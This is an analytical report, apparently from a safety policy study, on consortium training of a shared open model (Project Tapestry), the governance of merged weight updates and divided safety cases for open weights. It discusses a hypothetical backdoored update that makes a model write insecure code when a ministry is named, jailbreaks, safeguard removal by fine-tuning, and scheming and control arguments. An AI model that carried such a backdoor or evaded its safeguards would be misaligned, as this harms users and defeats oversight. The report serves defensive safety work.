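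The trade association charges membership fees, and top-tier members get a seat on its policy steering committee. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". Companies join Tapestry separately, through a letter of intent, so paying dues does not buy them a place in the training. But the association lists supporting Tapestry as one of its three areas of work. A partner who wanted to delay a release would have the same reason for doubt as at the Linux Foundation, because both organizations campaign for open models.

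The two bodies share a 2026 fundraising target of more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing. The computing equals about 88 million chip-hours, seven times what the example consortium needs for its training run, but the target covers all the Alliance's work on open data, models and agents. According to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, the US tax authority has yet to approve the 501(c)(3) body's tax-exempt status, so donors can't be sure their gifts are deductible.

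The AI Alliance (2026) launched Tapestry on 8 April 2026. In its launch statement, it promised that the 501(c)(3) body would host the platform and the Alliance's own models, and that a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project. Forming a legal entity and a first set of governance rules was still listed as current work in September.

### How the partners would train one model

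About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 to plan the architecture, which Nguyen calls "N+1": one shared base and many adapted versions. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* and a reference document from the AI Alliance (2026) describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A central coordinator sends every partner a copy of the shared base.
2. Each partner continues pre-training its copy on its own data and its own computers, for hundreds or thousands of training steps.
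3. The partner subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has and sends back the difference, called a weight delta.
4. Reviewers examine the deltas. The coordinator merges the accepted ones into the base and sends the new version to everyone.

Then the cycle repeats. Suppose one of the base's weights is 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia, so the deltas are +0.06 and +0.02. If the coordinator averages them equally, the new shared value is 0.54. If India's delta counts three times as much, the new value is 0.55. The planned method, which is based on an algorithm called DiLoCo, is somewhat more elaborate. It treats the combined delta as a direction and uses another optimisation rule to choose the step.

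In ordinary training, chips exchange information after every step or every few steps, which requires very fast links inside one data centre. A delta for the example consortium's model would be about 400 gigabytes and take almost an hour to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The partners could tolerate that delay once every thousand steps, but not after every step.

The five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 together used much the same technique, with only ten steps between merges. The Alliance prefers the term "consortium training" to "federated learning" because it expects the participants to be a few dozen large institutions instead of many phones or hospitals. Flower Labs (2025), a Tapestry member, reports using such methods to pre-train a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2023 and a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024. The example consortium's model would be almost thirty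 times as large as the 2024 model.

Partners can also choose how much to share. They can publish a dataset, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, keep it on their own computers and return only deltas, or use it only for derivatives that the consortium never sees. This choice matters a lot for a shared safety case because it determines whether anyone else can check what went into the base model.

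### Anti-capture, review and rollback

Nguyen told the Paris workshop that partners should not "have things yanked from you because somebody changed their business model". He calls this principle anti-capture and wants both the architecture and policy to enforce it. Each partner already has its data, its computers and a copy of the latest base, so it can carry on if the project collapses or the others expel it.

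This protects what a partner already has, but not its influence over the next version. The coordinator merges the deltas centrally, so whoever controls the coordinator decides whose work goes in. A partner whose deltas were repeatedly rejected could leave with the last base and train alone, but most partners could not afford to keep up, as with other forks of a base model.

A partner could also gain control through the way contributions are weighted. According to the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Repo Guide*, the prototype code, which runs on a tiny demonstration model, includes rules for minimum quality and for weighting contributions to prevent capture. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* charter still lists the weighting as an open question, along with how often to merge and who decides that. If the coordinator weights deltas by the amount of training behind them, a partner with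 half the chips has half the influence. If it counts every partner equally, a small and careless partner has as much influence as a national laboratory, and a large company could gain influence by enrolling its subsidiaries.

The anti-capture design also makes it harder to withdraw a dangerous model. If testers found that the base model gave serious help with making a pathogen, the steward would want every partner to stop using it. But the steward could only ask, even before the weights were public, because the partners designed the system so that nobody could take the model away from them. A contract could make an exception for emergencies, but the partners would want to know who could declare one.

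Wampler's plan for reviewing contributions borrows from open-source software. The project would keep a versioned history of deltas, give reviewers rights like those of software maintainers, and be able to roll back a single delta. Rollback in code often means undoing one change, but it is harder for a model because later training builds on everything already in the base.

Suppose the example consortium trains its model in ten equal rounds and then discovers a fault in the delta that one member sent in round three. It could subtract that delta from the final weights at almost no cost. But all nine members started rounds four to ten from a base that contained the fault, so their later deltas may carry traces of it. To remove those traces properly, the consortium would have to merge the stored deltas from round three without the faulty one and repeat the remaining seven rounds. That would cost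 about $17.5 million in chip rental, compared with $25 million for the original run. A steward under pressure would be tempted to subtract the delta, test the result and skip the retraining.

Rollback is therefore most useful soon after a merge, so the consortium has reason to test each new base thoroughly before sending it out. Rollback does not change published weights or derivatives partners have already built.

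### What Milestone Zero found

The first results came from two proofs of concept, which the Alliance calls Milestone Zero and which ended on 1 September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page lists four sites: BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian model developer; Monash University in Australia; and two others in Sydney and Virginia. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, and each site kept its training data local.

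The partners varied the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same. Halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This penalty may change with larger models and more sites, and the next experiments are meant to move from two nodes to many. But it is large, and hard to reconcile with the launch material, which presented training spread around the world as already shown to match training in one place.

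Quality also conflicts with privacy. According to the Alliance's reference document, deltas reveal less about individual training examples than step-by-step updates do, because hundreds or thousands of steps dilute each example's effect. If partners merge twice as often to get a better model, each delta covers half as many steps, so the dilution is weaker. Reviewers also have twice as many deltas to examine.

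Unequal hardware limited how much the sites benefited from each other's training. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its peer. The drug companies avoided this problem by making every round wait for the slowest company, which caused delays. In Tapestry, nodes waited for each other only up to a set limit, and a site whose peer dropped off continued from the latest update it had. That makes training more robust, but the best-equipped partner benefits least from the others. A project meant to spread influence over AI would have to correct for this, probably by having fast partners wait or giving slower ones more chips.

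The partners continued pre-training a model on culturally grounded text, hoping it would come to reflect a particular society's values. The most interesting finding was that this changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. For example, after such training a model might agree in a survey that family duty comes before ambition, yet give a user choosing between two jobs the same advice as before.

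In June, the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. The later finding doesn't refute that, but it means survey scores alone would be poor evidence of such progress. Safety tests call for the same caution, because a model that correctly answers questions about dangerous requests may still help when somebody makes one. The project deserves credit for publishing a result that went against its hopes.

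### The roadmap and its conditions

Milestone One was due to run from September to November 2026, with OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile-industry body GSMA joining the consortium. Its three tasks were to train across many sites with very different computing power, close the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and turn a first draft of the data rules into a framework that partners can sign.

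The project planned to train a small base model from scratch and make its first derivatives by the end of 2026. Early use in industry and government would follow in the first half of 2027, and an attempt at frontier scale in summer 2027 or later. The work group for base training also plans to start with somebody else's open-weight model and move to bases the consortium owns once it has enough computing, data and experience. It has not yet chosen the starting model. Every partner would inherit any faults in that model, so the choice is a safety decision as well as a technical one.

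Progress from one stage to the next depends on technical proof points, partner commitments, available computing, ready-to-use data, and funding. The frontier-scale attempt depends on computing, data, and capital. Neither list includes safety, though the technical proof points could cover it. If a safety test is meant to be able to block the move to a larger model, the roadmap would be the obvious place to say so.

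The computing condition may be the hardest to meet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such training is technically feasible at the frontier and is growing about twentyfold a year, but that developers using it are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing this decade. That forecast may be too pessimistic for Tapestry because it is partly about home users, who have fewer chips and worse connections than national laboratories. But the laboratories would still have to divert chips from their own projects.

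### When reviewers cannot see the data

A weight delta is as unreadable as the weights themselves, and a Tapestry partner may be legally barred from showing anyone the data used to produce it. Reviewers can therefore find out what the model learned only by adding the delta to the base model and testing the result.

This undermines one of the most useful arguments in a safety case. The example consortium wanted to claim that its developers had kept material on pathogens out of pre-training. If one of its members trains on a private archive of laboratory records, the steward can only take the member's word for that. The members could all run the same filter on their own premises and let an outside auditor inspect the results there. That would be slower and more expensive than filtering one central dataset, but no data would have to move.

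Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, made the related argument in Paris that developers must be able to trace versions of a model back to their training data if a government later wants to audit or remove the influence of some text. In Tapestry, part of that trail would be in the partners' private records, so the steward would need the right to require the partners to keep them.

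A delta can also carry a hidden fault. A malicious employee at one partner could train the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular ministry. The model would behave normally on every test that left out the ministry's name. An honest partner could introduce the same fault unknowingly, for example by training on web pages where somebody had planted the examples. Reviewers missed the back door in XZ Utils even though they could read most of the code, and they can't read a delta that way.

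Averaging gives some protection because, with nine equal members, each delta counts for only a ninth, although an attacker can compensate by sending a delta nine times as large. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* guide recommends monitoring the statistics of updates and considering merging methods that resist outliers, which would catch a crude attack of that sort. But a partner with texts in a rare language will also send unusual updates, so a strict filter would exclude contributions that Tapestry was set up to attract.

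The privacy tools make review harder still. Tapestry's security work group is considering secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator compute the sum of several updates without seeing any one of them. In a simple version, India adds a secret random number to its update and Australia subtracts the same number from its own. Each update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. The coordinator cannot inspect India's update or roll it back, because it only ever sees the masked version. Researchers have designed protocols that screen updates while keeping them hidden, but the consortium would have to show that they work for models with billions of parameters. Otherwise it has to choose between keeping updates private and letting reviewers inspect them.

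Keeping data local does not guarantee that it stays private. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates participants send, and large models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports that Wampler called memorisation of private data one of the hard problems and therefore regards evaluation as central. The work group is also considering differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on the model and adds random noise, usually making the model somewhat worse.

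Testing for memorisation is awkward, because only the partner that owns a text can recognise it. Before training, each partner could plant a few made-up sentences in its data and later check whether the merged base can complete them. This check should happen in every round, before the coordinator sends the new base to the other partners, because any leaked text would go with it.

### Local safety work and undecided release gates

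Tapestry's partners would own and control their derivatives, and the architecture lets them do the post-training, safety work and deployment themselves. This suits partners that need different safeguards, such as a hospital network and a ministry of education. But partners also differ in budget and skill, and a base model without safety training is an easy starting point for one that wants to do very little safety work. The steward could state assumptions of use, such as a required filter for biological questions, but it could not control whether partners followed them.

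The AI Alliance's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group* charter poses as an open question which parts of safety should be universal constraints in the base model and which should be each partner's choice. Some cases look easy, since most partners would accept a universal ban on explaining how to make nerve gas but would want their own rules on how to discuss religion. Cybersecurity is harder because a government partner may want capabilities that the others would rather keep out of a public model. The consortium needs an answer before it trains the base, because anything it wants to exclude from the shared weights has to be excluded from every partner's contribution.

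The event page for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) promises that partners' alignment choices "never leak into the shared global base". That can hold for fine-tuning that a partner keeps to itself, but it is less convincing for continued pre-training on local text, which goes back into the base as a delta. Milestone Zero found that such text can change at least a model's statements about values, and nobody outside the partner can inspect the text that caused the change.

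On paper, the Evaluation & Certification group is responsible for release. The AI Alliance's *Work Groups* overview assigns it capability, cultural alignment, safety, benchmark design, certification criteria, audit evidence and release gates, which are checks a model must pass before it can ship. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* site for technical contributors adds that the group will define what evidence models, training pipelines and participants must produce before others accept a claim of safety or certification. This describes the job of maintaining a safety case well. Including participants matters when much of the evidence is on their premises.

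Both documents describe a remit, but neither sets a score that would block a release, names the people who would apply it or explains whether the governing board could overrule them. The technical site labels all the work groups provisional. The evaluation group also may not be independent, because its members could come from the organisations whose deltas and derivatives they have to judge.

The overview's diagram of the model's life cycle puts evaluation after the partners have adapted the base and just before deployment. That is a sensible place to check a finished product, but the riskiest step for the consortium comes earlier, when it publishes the shared weights. Even before publication, every partner receives a full copy of the new model after each merge. The base would have to pass an evaluation before partners receive each new copy, and a stricter one before public release.

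A gate on derivatives would also have little force against a partner that owns its model outright. The Alliance could refuse to certify the model under a program like Certified Kubernetes. That would matter to a partner selling to cautious hospitals or banks, but a government that built a model for its own ministries could deploy it uncertified.

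## Linux in safety-critical systems: dividing a safety case between maintainers and users

If Tapestry's partners each adapt and deploy a shared base, no single body can argue that all the resulting products are safe. Companies that put Linux into cars and medical devices have had the same problem for years. The people who write the kernel don't know whether a given copy will play films or warn a driver about failing brakes. Since 2019 the Linux Foundation has worked on the problem through ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), the closest precedent for dividing the safety case of a shared model.

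### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. Engineers who follow it normally start with the whole car, list what could hurt people, and work down to requirements for each part. A supplier that sells the same part to many car makers can't do this, so the standard lets it develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes how the part will be used, records those conditions as "assumptions of use", and shows that the part is safe enough if they hold.

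For example, the supplier of an operating system might assume that a separate timer will restart the computer if it freezes. The car maker, which the standard calls the integrator, then has to fit such a timer or show that the car doesn't need one. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier also provides safety requirements, analyses of how the part can fail, and a safety manual for installing and testing it. The chip maker Microchip tells integrators to verify and fulfil every assumption. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* explains that integrators must also check that the part's specification matches what the car needs, and test the part in the finished system.

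McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor for cars. Car makers might put one at each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. They found that analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A base model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a steward would have to choose a few to analyse and say clearly that it had not analysed the rest.

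### What ELISA delivered, and who obtained certificates

ELISA's founding members were Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota. Companies already used Linux in critical systems, but earlier attempts to certify it had failed, according to a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *State of the art for "safe Linux"*. Olin (2019), in *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*, blamed the lack of a clear method.

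ELISA develops shared tools, processes and documents, but does not produce a safe version of Linux. It warns in its FAQ that its output "cannot engineer your system to be safe" and cannot relieve companies of their legal obligations and liabilities. The documents contributed to its engineering-process group include a checklist of the difficulties safety engineers have with Linux and an analysis of how parts of a Linux system can interfere with one another.

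ELISA has also tried to write down what parts of the kernel are supposed to do, because testers need something to compare the code with. The ELISA Project's *Defining Linux Kernel Requirements and Test Specifications out of the Kernel Tree* (2026) reports that maintainers at a 2024 conference agreed that such requirements help to preserve the intended design. ELISA members began with functions in the tracing subsystem, which records what the kernel is doing. The project's *Linux Kernel Requirements* (2025) proposes that a maintainer sign off each requirement. Otherwise, a failed test might only show that the requirement's writer had misunderstood the code.

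A year later, maintainers doubted that keeping specifications and tests up to date would be worth the work. The ELISA Project's *Safety Architecture WG Updates 2026* (2026) reports that they also worried that contributors would interpret the same English sentence differently. The group's top priority was still to get its work on tracing and one other part of the kernel accepted. Kernel maintainers would do much of the upkeep, while car makers would get most of the benefit. A consortium would find this easier because it could make documentation part of its developers' jobs.

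The safety certificates for Linux went to companies. In May 2025 Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, announced that the certifier exida had approved its In-Vehicle Operating System as a safety element out of context at ASIL B, on a scale from A to D where D is the strictest. Customers get a safety guidance document with assumptions of use, and the certification covers only named hardware, beginning with a Renesas chip. Jones (2025) notes in *It's raining Linux certifications* that Red Hat's engineers were extracting requirements from Linux's manual pages and trying to trace them to tests.

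Two other announcements sound similar but report weaker results. The software company Codethink published a safety assessment of its CTRL OS for uses up to ASIL D, according to exida's *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025). But exida's *CTRL OS Baseline Assessment* finds that the "activities planned" for the system meet baseline expectations, so it endorses a method more than a finished product. The car-software company Elektrobit advertises a Linux that meets ASIL B, but a footnote to its *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications* explains that this rests on a positive feasibility report from the testing body TÜV Nord.

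In a consortium, too, the steward could supply shared evidence while companies with products and customers obtained certificates. However, the steward would have to do more than ELISA does. Red Hat could study the public source code and write the missing requirements itself, but a company that downloads the example consortium's model can't reconstruct what the developers filtered out of 15 trillion tokens.

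ISO 26262 also calls for a written agreement between customer and supplier on who does which safety work. Kernel developers don't sign such agreements with car makers, so Lukas Bulwahn proposed a "pseudo" version, which *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project* develops. The example consortium could sign real agreements with its nine members, but not with strangers who download the weights.

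### Which AI safety arguments survive a download

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. They compare the types to four reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber doesn't steal, and the head of the security service says the diamond is safe.

An inability argument is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers list ways to cause a disaster, design harmless tasks that need the same skills, and fine-tune the model to do those tasks. If it still fails, they have some evidence that it couldn't help cause the disaster. This argument holds up best after open release because the testers already assume that nothing restricts the model. They still need a margin for improvements that other people make later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on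 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that researchers don't yet know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

A control argument is the claim that safeguards contain a model that may be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues require secure weights for this argument, so the steward can't use it after publishing the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still make a control argument for its own product, with accounts, filters and logs as the safeguards.

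In a trustworthiness argument, the steward claims that the model could do harm but reliably behaves well. After release, the steward can claim this only about the exact version it tested, because others can train the safeguards away. Casper and colleagues conclude that defences can only make this take more work. The argument is still useful to honest users who leave the model unchanged.

The remaining type is deference, in which people rely on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe. McDermid and colleagues point out that an adviser trained on the same data might share the model's faults. The adviser's judgement of the published version would also not cover later derivatives.

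The consortium would therefore rely mostly on the inability argument, which gets weaker as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, to have some of the dangerous capabilities. If the steward can no longer argue inability, it has no good argument for publishing the weights.

Developers' existing safety cases are also hard for customers to reuse. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot maker that wanted its programmers to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had published a case that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. But the case covered use inside Google, with Google's oversight. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean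 more than $1 billion, while the robot maker wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The case also left known objections unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that this was really a control case, because a customer gets the model but not Google's oversight. They want developers to supply safety cases for models as components, with assumptions of use and an analysis of likely failures. Their exercise was a 12-week role play by a small team, so it can't show how often real customers have this problem, but the lack of Google's oversight would affect any outside customer.

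### A divided safety case for the example consortium

Suppose the example consortium publishes its base model together with a reference assistant, a version that it has post-trained and tested. A software company offers the assistant to hospital laboratories, whose staff use it to look up procedures and draft test reports. The company's top claim is:

*The product is acceptably safe for trained laboratory staff at these hospitals, who check every draft before it reaches a doctor.*

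Only the company can make this claim, because the steward knows nothing about the hospitals. To support it, the steward supplies four claims with evidence:

- **Pathogens:** Even with open weights, and after further training with up to 10% of the original computing, the model does not give untrained people significant new help in making a pathogen. The evidence is the filtering records and outside specialists' report described earlier.
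- **Refusals:** The reference assistant refuses dangerous requests at a stated rate. The evidence is a set of attacks by outside testers on that exact version.
- **Known errors:** The assistant gets a number or unit wrong in one of every 200 test reports, in six languages. The evidence is the results and the test code.
- **Identity:** The published files are the ones the steward tested. The evidence is a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can recompute and that changes if any weight does.

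The 10% margin follows the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. For this model, the margin comes to $2.5 million in chip rental. A government or large company could spend more, so the steward should state the limit openly.

The steward passes these assumptions of use to deployers:

- They use the published version unchanged, or repeat the steward's tests after changing it.
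- They use it only in the six tested languages.
- A qualified person checks any output that could affect somebody's health.
- The model cannot place orders or operate equipment.
- They receive the steward's fault notices and can switch the model off within a day.

The company has to show that it meets these conditions. It also claims that only laboratory staff can log in, that the staff catch 95% of wrong numbers and units, and that the laboratories can work without the product. Its evidence for the 95% is a trial in which it planted errors in drafts.

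Multiplying the two error rates (1/200 × 5/100) gives one draft in 4,000 that reaches a doctor with a wrong number or unit. If the laboratories produce 400 drafts a day, that is one every ten days. The company must argue that this is acceptable or add another safeguard, such as ordinary software that compares each number with the measuring instrument's record. The true rate may be higher, because staff who know they are in a trial probably read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon.

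The comparison with car parts fails for deliberate misuse. A car maker wants its brakes to work, so it has good reason to follow the supplier's manual, but someone who wants to make a pathogen will ignore the assumptions of use. Those assumptions can help prevent accidents, but claims about deliberate misuse of open weights have to hold without the user's cooperation. The pathogen claim, unlike the others, therefore accounts for hostile training.

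### Which claims lapse after fine-tuning

Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant on a billion tokens of laboratory procedures for about $1,700. Some of the procedures describe how to grow dangerous bacteria for diagnosis.

| Claim | Who made it | Status for the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| It gives no significant help with pathogens | Steward | In doubt: the company has added material of the kind the steward filtered out. The specialists' report helps only if they trained on comparable material |
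| It refuses dangerous requests at the stated rate | Steward | Lapses until the company repeats the tests |
| It gets a number or unit wrong in one report in 200 | Steward | Lapses until the company repeats the tests, even if the model has improved |
| The files are the ones the steward tested | Steward | Lapses; still true of the original |
| Staff catch 95% of wrong numbers and units | Company | In doubt: the new version may make errors that are harder to spot |
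| Only laboratory staff can log in | Company | Stands |
| The laboratories can work without the product | Company | Stands |

The company has used less than a thousandth of the training that the steward's 10% margin allows, but the content of the training also matters. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

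If the new tests show that the fine-tuned version gives more help with pathogens than the specialists managed to get, the steward's claim about the original weights was wrong too, because anyone else could do the same fine-tuning for $1,700. Every copy is affected, so the members' agreements should require them to report such results, even from private derivatives.

The company could weaken the pathogen claim without any training, for example by connecting the assistant to a library of microbiology papers. The model could then retrieve information that the developers had kept out of its training data. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a model gains tools or when its data, training methods, architecture or form of release changes.

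### Who updates the case, and who reviews it

The steward would update the claims about the shared model, and each deployer would update the claims about its own product. Besides the changes that Tse and colleagues list, several events outside the consortium should trigger a review:

- a serious accident or a credible report of misuse
- a derivative that exceeds a limit in the steward's case
- a new technique that makes fine-tuning much cheaper or more effective
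- the end of the year of expected improvements that the case allowed for.

That last trigger amounts to an expiry date, which is useful because a review would otherwise depend on somebody noticing a problem. The consortium should set aside money for these reviews before release, while members still care about the model.

Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke the certificate if it doesn't. For an open model, revoking the certificate would not stop the copies already running.

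The same people should not write and review the case, because writers look for evidence that supports their conclusion. Clymer and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice the gaps. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people in 2006. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to make people look for what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would use both, with outside experts writing a risk case to challenge the developer's safety case.

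In the example consortium, the steward's staff could write the safety case, while an outside laboratory, paid a fee fixed before anyone knew the results, wrote the risk case. A panel with no employees of the nine members would review both, and the members would then vote without being able to edit either document. This would be slower and cost more than an internal review. But the members will all be waiting to use the model in their products, so an internal reviewer would be under pressure to approve it.

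The people who vote also need to understand what they are approving. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain a case, predict the effects of a change, and say what they don't understand. They designed tests for this but have not tried them on anyone. Even a simple version would help a consortium, because a delegate who can't name the weakest claim in the case is probably voting to suit their company's schedule.

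### The objection that nobody has specified what a model should do

Safety engineers usually look for ways a part can deviate from its intended function. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that this works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow, and call extending it to general-purpose AI speculative. It is clear whether a timer has restarted the computer within a tenth of a second, but the right answer to a question about growing bacteria depends on who is asking and why.

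Without a specification, it is also hard to say what counts as a failure, let alone show that failures are rare enough. McDermid and colleagues mention targets for conventional systems of at most one unsafe failure per million operations, while attacks on AI models have succeeded in tens of percent of tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests that resemble real use, with no failures. Even those tests would provide little evidence about the failure rate under attack, because an attacker chooses the questions most likely to work.

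Like a base model, Linux was never fully specified, but a programmer can read a kernel function and trace a requirement to particular lines, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Red Hat's engineers took requirements for Linux from manual pages, and ELISA asks maintainers to confirm what existing code is meant to do.

The steward doesn't need to specify everything the model should do. It can limit the help a model gives with pathogens without defining the right answer to every biology question. The deployer can specify a narrow job, such as copying an instrument's readings into a report correctly. As Red Hat does with hardware, the steward could name a few reference uses that its evidence covers and treat everything else as untested. Those uses would cover less than many users of a general-purpose model would like, but somebody could check the steward's claims about them.

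Deployers can also surround the model with better-specified components. Elektrobit's Linux runs on a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and hosts monitors to watch it. According to Automotive World, the testing body TÜV SÜD certified the base of that hypervisor to ASIL B when the Linux product was not yet fully certified. In the hospital example, the software that compares numbers with the instrument's record does a similar job. That software can't judge whether advice about a procedure is sound, so a deployer might add another AI model to check it.

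McDermid and colleagues warn that two models adapted from the same base may share its limitations. Consortium members would be especially prone to the mistake of building a checker from the same base as the model it checks, because the shared base is the cheapest model they could use.

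## Testing weights before release: shared benchmarks, worst-case fine-tuning and data filtering

The example consortium makes two claims about misuse in its safety case: that the reference assistant refuses dangerous requests at a stated rate, and that the base model gives untrained people no significant help with pathogens, even after hostile training. Standard benchmarks can measure refusals fairly easily. To test the pathogen claim, somebody has to try to make the model dangerous. The developers can improve their chances of passing this test by removing hazardous material from the training data.

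### What AILuminate grades

AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, is the nearest thing to a neutral industry test of refusals. It has 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to LatticeFlow AI's *MLCommons / AILuminate*. The categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official grading.

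An automatic grader marks each answer as acceptable or not. MLCommons built it by combining and fine-tuning open models for evaluating safety. The system under test then gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mostly on how it compares with a reference built from small open models from 2024. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference. Only "Excellent" sets an absolute limit, which is fewer than one bad answer in a thousand.

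A safety case needs the failure rate behind the grade. If the reference gave bad answers to 4% of prompts, a system that did so for 1.9% would be graded Very Good despite failing on about one prompt in 53. Testing on 12,000 hidden prompts can measure the rate fairly precisely. If a system failed on none of them, the safety case could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 4,000 similar prompts.

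Version 1.0 of the benchmark was limited to English and to single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. It left out hazards that need a longer conversation to show up, such as bias. It also did little to test models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has since added French and a separate jailbreak benchmark that uses text and images. It is also developing tests for agents, according to its article *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

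AILuminate grades chat systems, so the example consortium could use it on its reference assistant but not on the base model, which has not learned to refuse requests. The grade would no longer apply once someone fine-tuned the assistant.

MLCommons is itself a consortium, and it grades models made by some of its fee-paying members. Experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop AILuminate alongside academics and civil society groups, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The hidden prompts make it hard for members to cheat, so their influence is more likely to affect which hazards the benchmark covers and how strictly it grades. Project Tapestry would have an additional conflict of interest if it used AILuminate, because Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons sits on the board of the body that hosts the project.

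### Model Risk Bench and the trouble with public questions

Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, with contributions from Microsoft and other companies. It builds on a white paper about open-weight models that Scovetta (2026) introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The bench supplies tests for five categories of risk: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and human-AI interaction, such as users trusting an answer too much. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026) that the code is on GitHub and that the security company Gray Swan contributed a dozen tests.

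Because the questions are public, anyone can rerun the tests and criticize them, which is harder with AILuminate's hidden prompts. But a developer can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles other questions. Gray Swan keeps its own *Frontier Hazard Tracker* questions private for this reason. A consortium could use public tests during development, when outside criticism is most useful, and hidden ones for the release decision.

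Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses part of the same list of risks in its Safety Index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The testers run open-weight models on their own machines without added safety filters, as a determined user would. They leave out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation and political preference.

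Scale AI has shown how a company might use such tests to improve a model. For *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), it tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. With the model's reasoning mode on, further training cut its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 but raised its score for refusing harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%. With reasoning off, the risk score was still 38.1 after training, so a safety case would have to state which mode it covers. Scale AI wrote the test, did the training and sells data and training services, so somebody else should repeat the measurement.

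In another experiment, Scale AI trained the larger Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline 59% of requests to profile people by traits such as religion, up from 8%. The training took 27 chip-hours and cost about $186. At that price, an honest deployer with a small budget can add this behaviour, but someone else can probably remove it for a similar amount.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as harmful as it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It made one version as capable as possible in biology, with web access, and another in cybersecurity, using contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. It then compared both with other open and closed models.

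OpenAI tested whether an attacker could push gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, a level at which its own policy calls for extra safeguards. The versions it fine-tuned to simulate an attack did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

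This is the right sort of evidence for an inability argument. OpenAI also had better training tools than most attackers, so its failure to reach High is stronger evidence than an amateur's failure would be.

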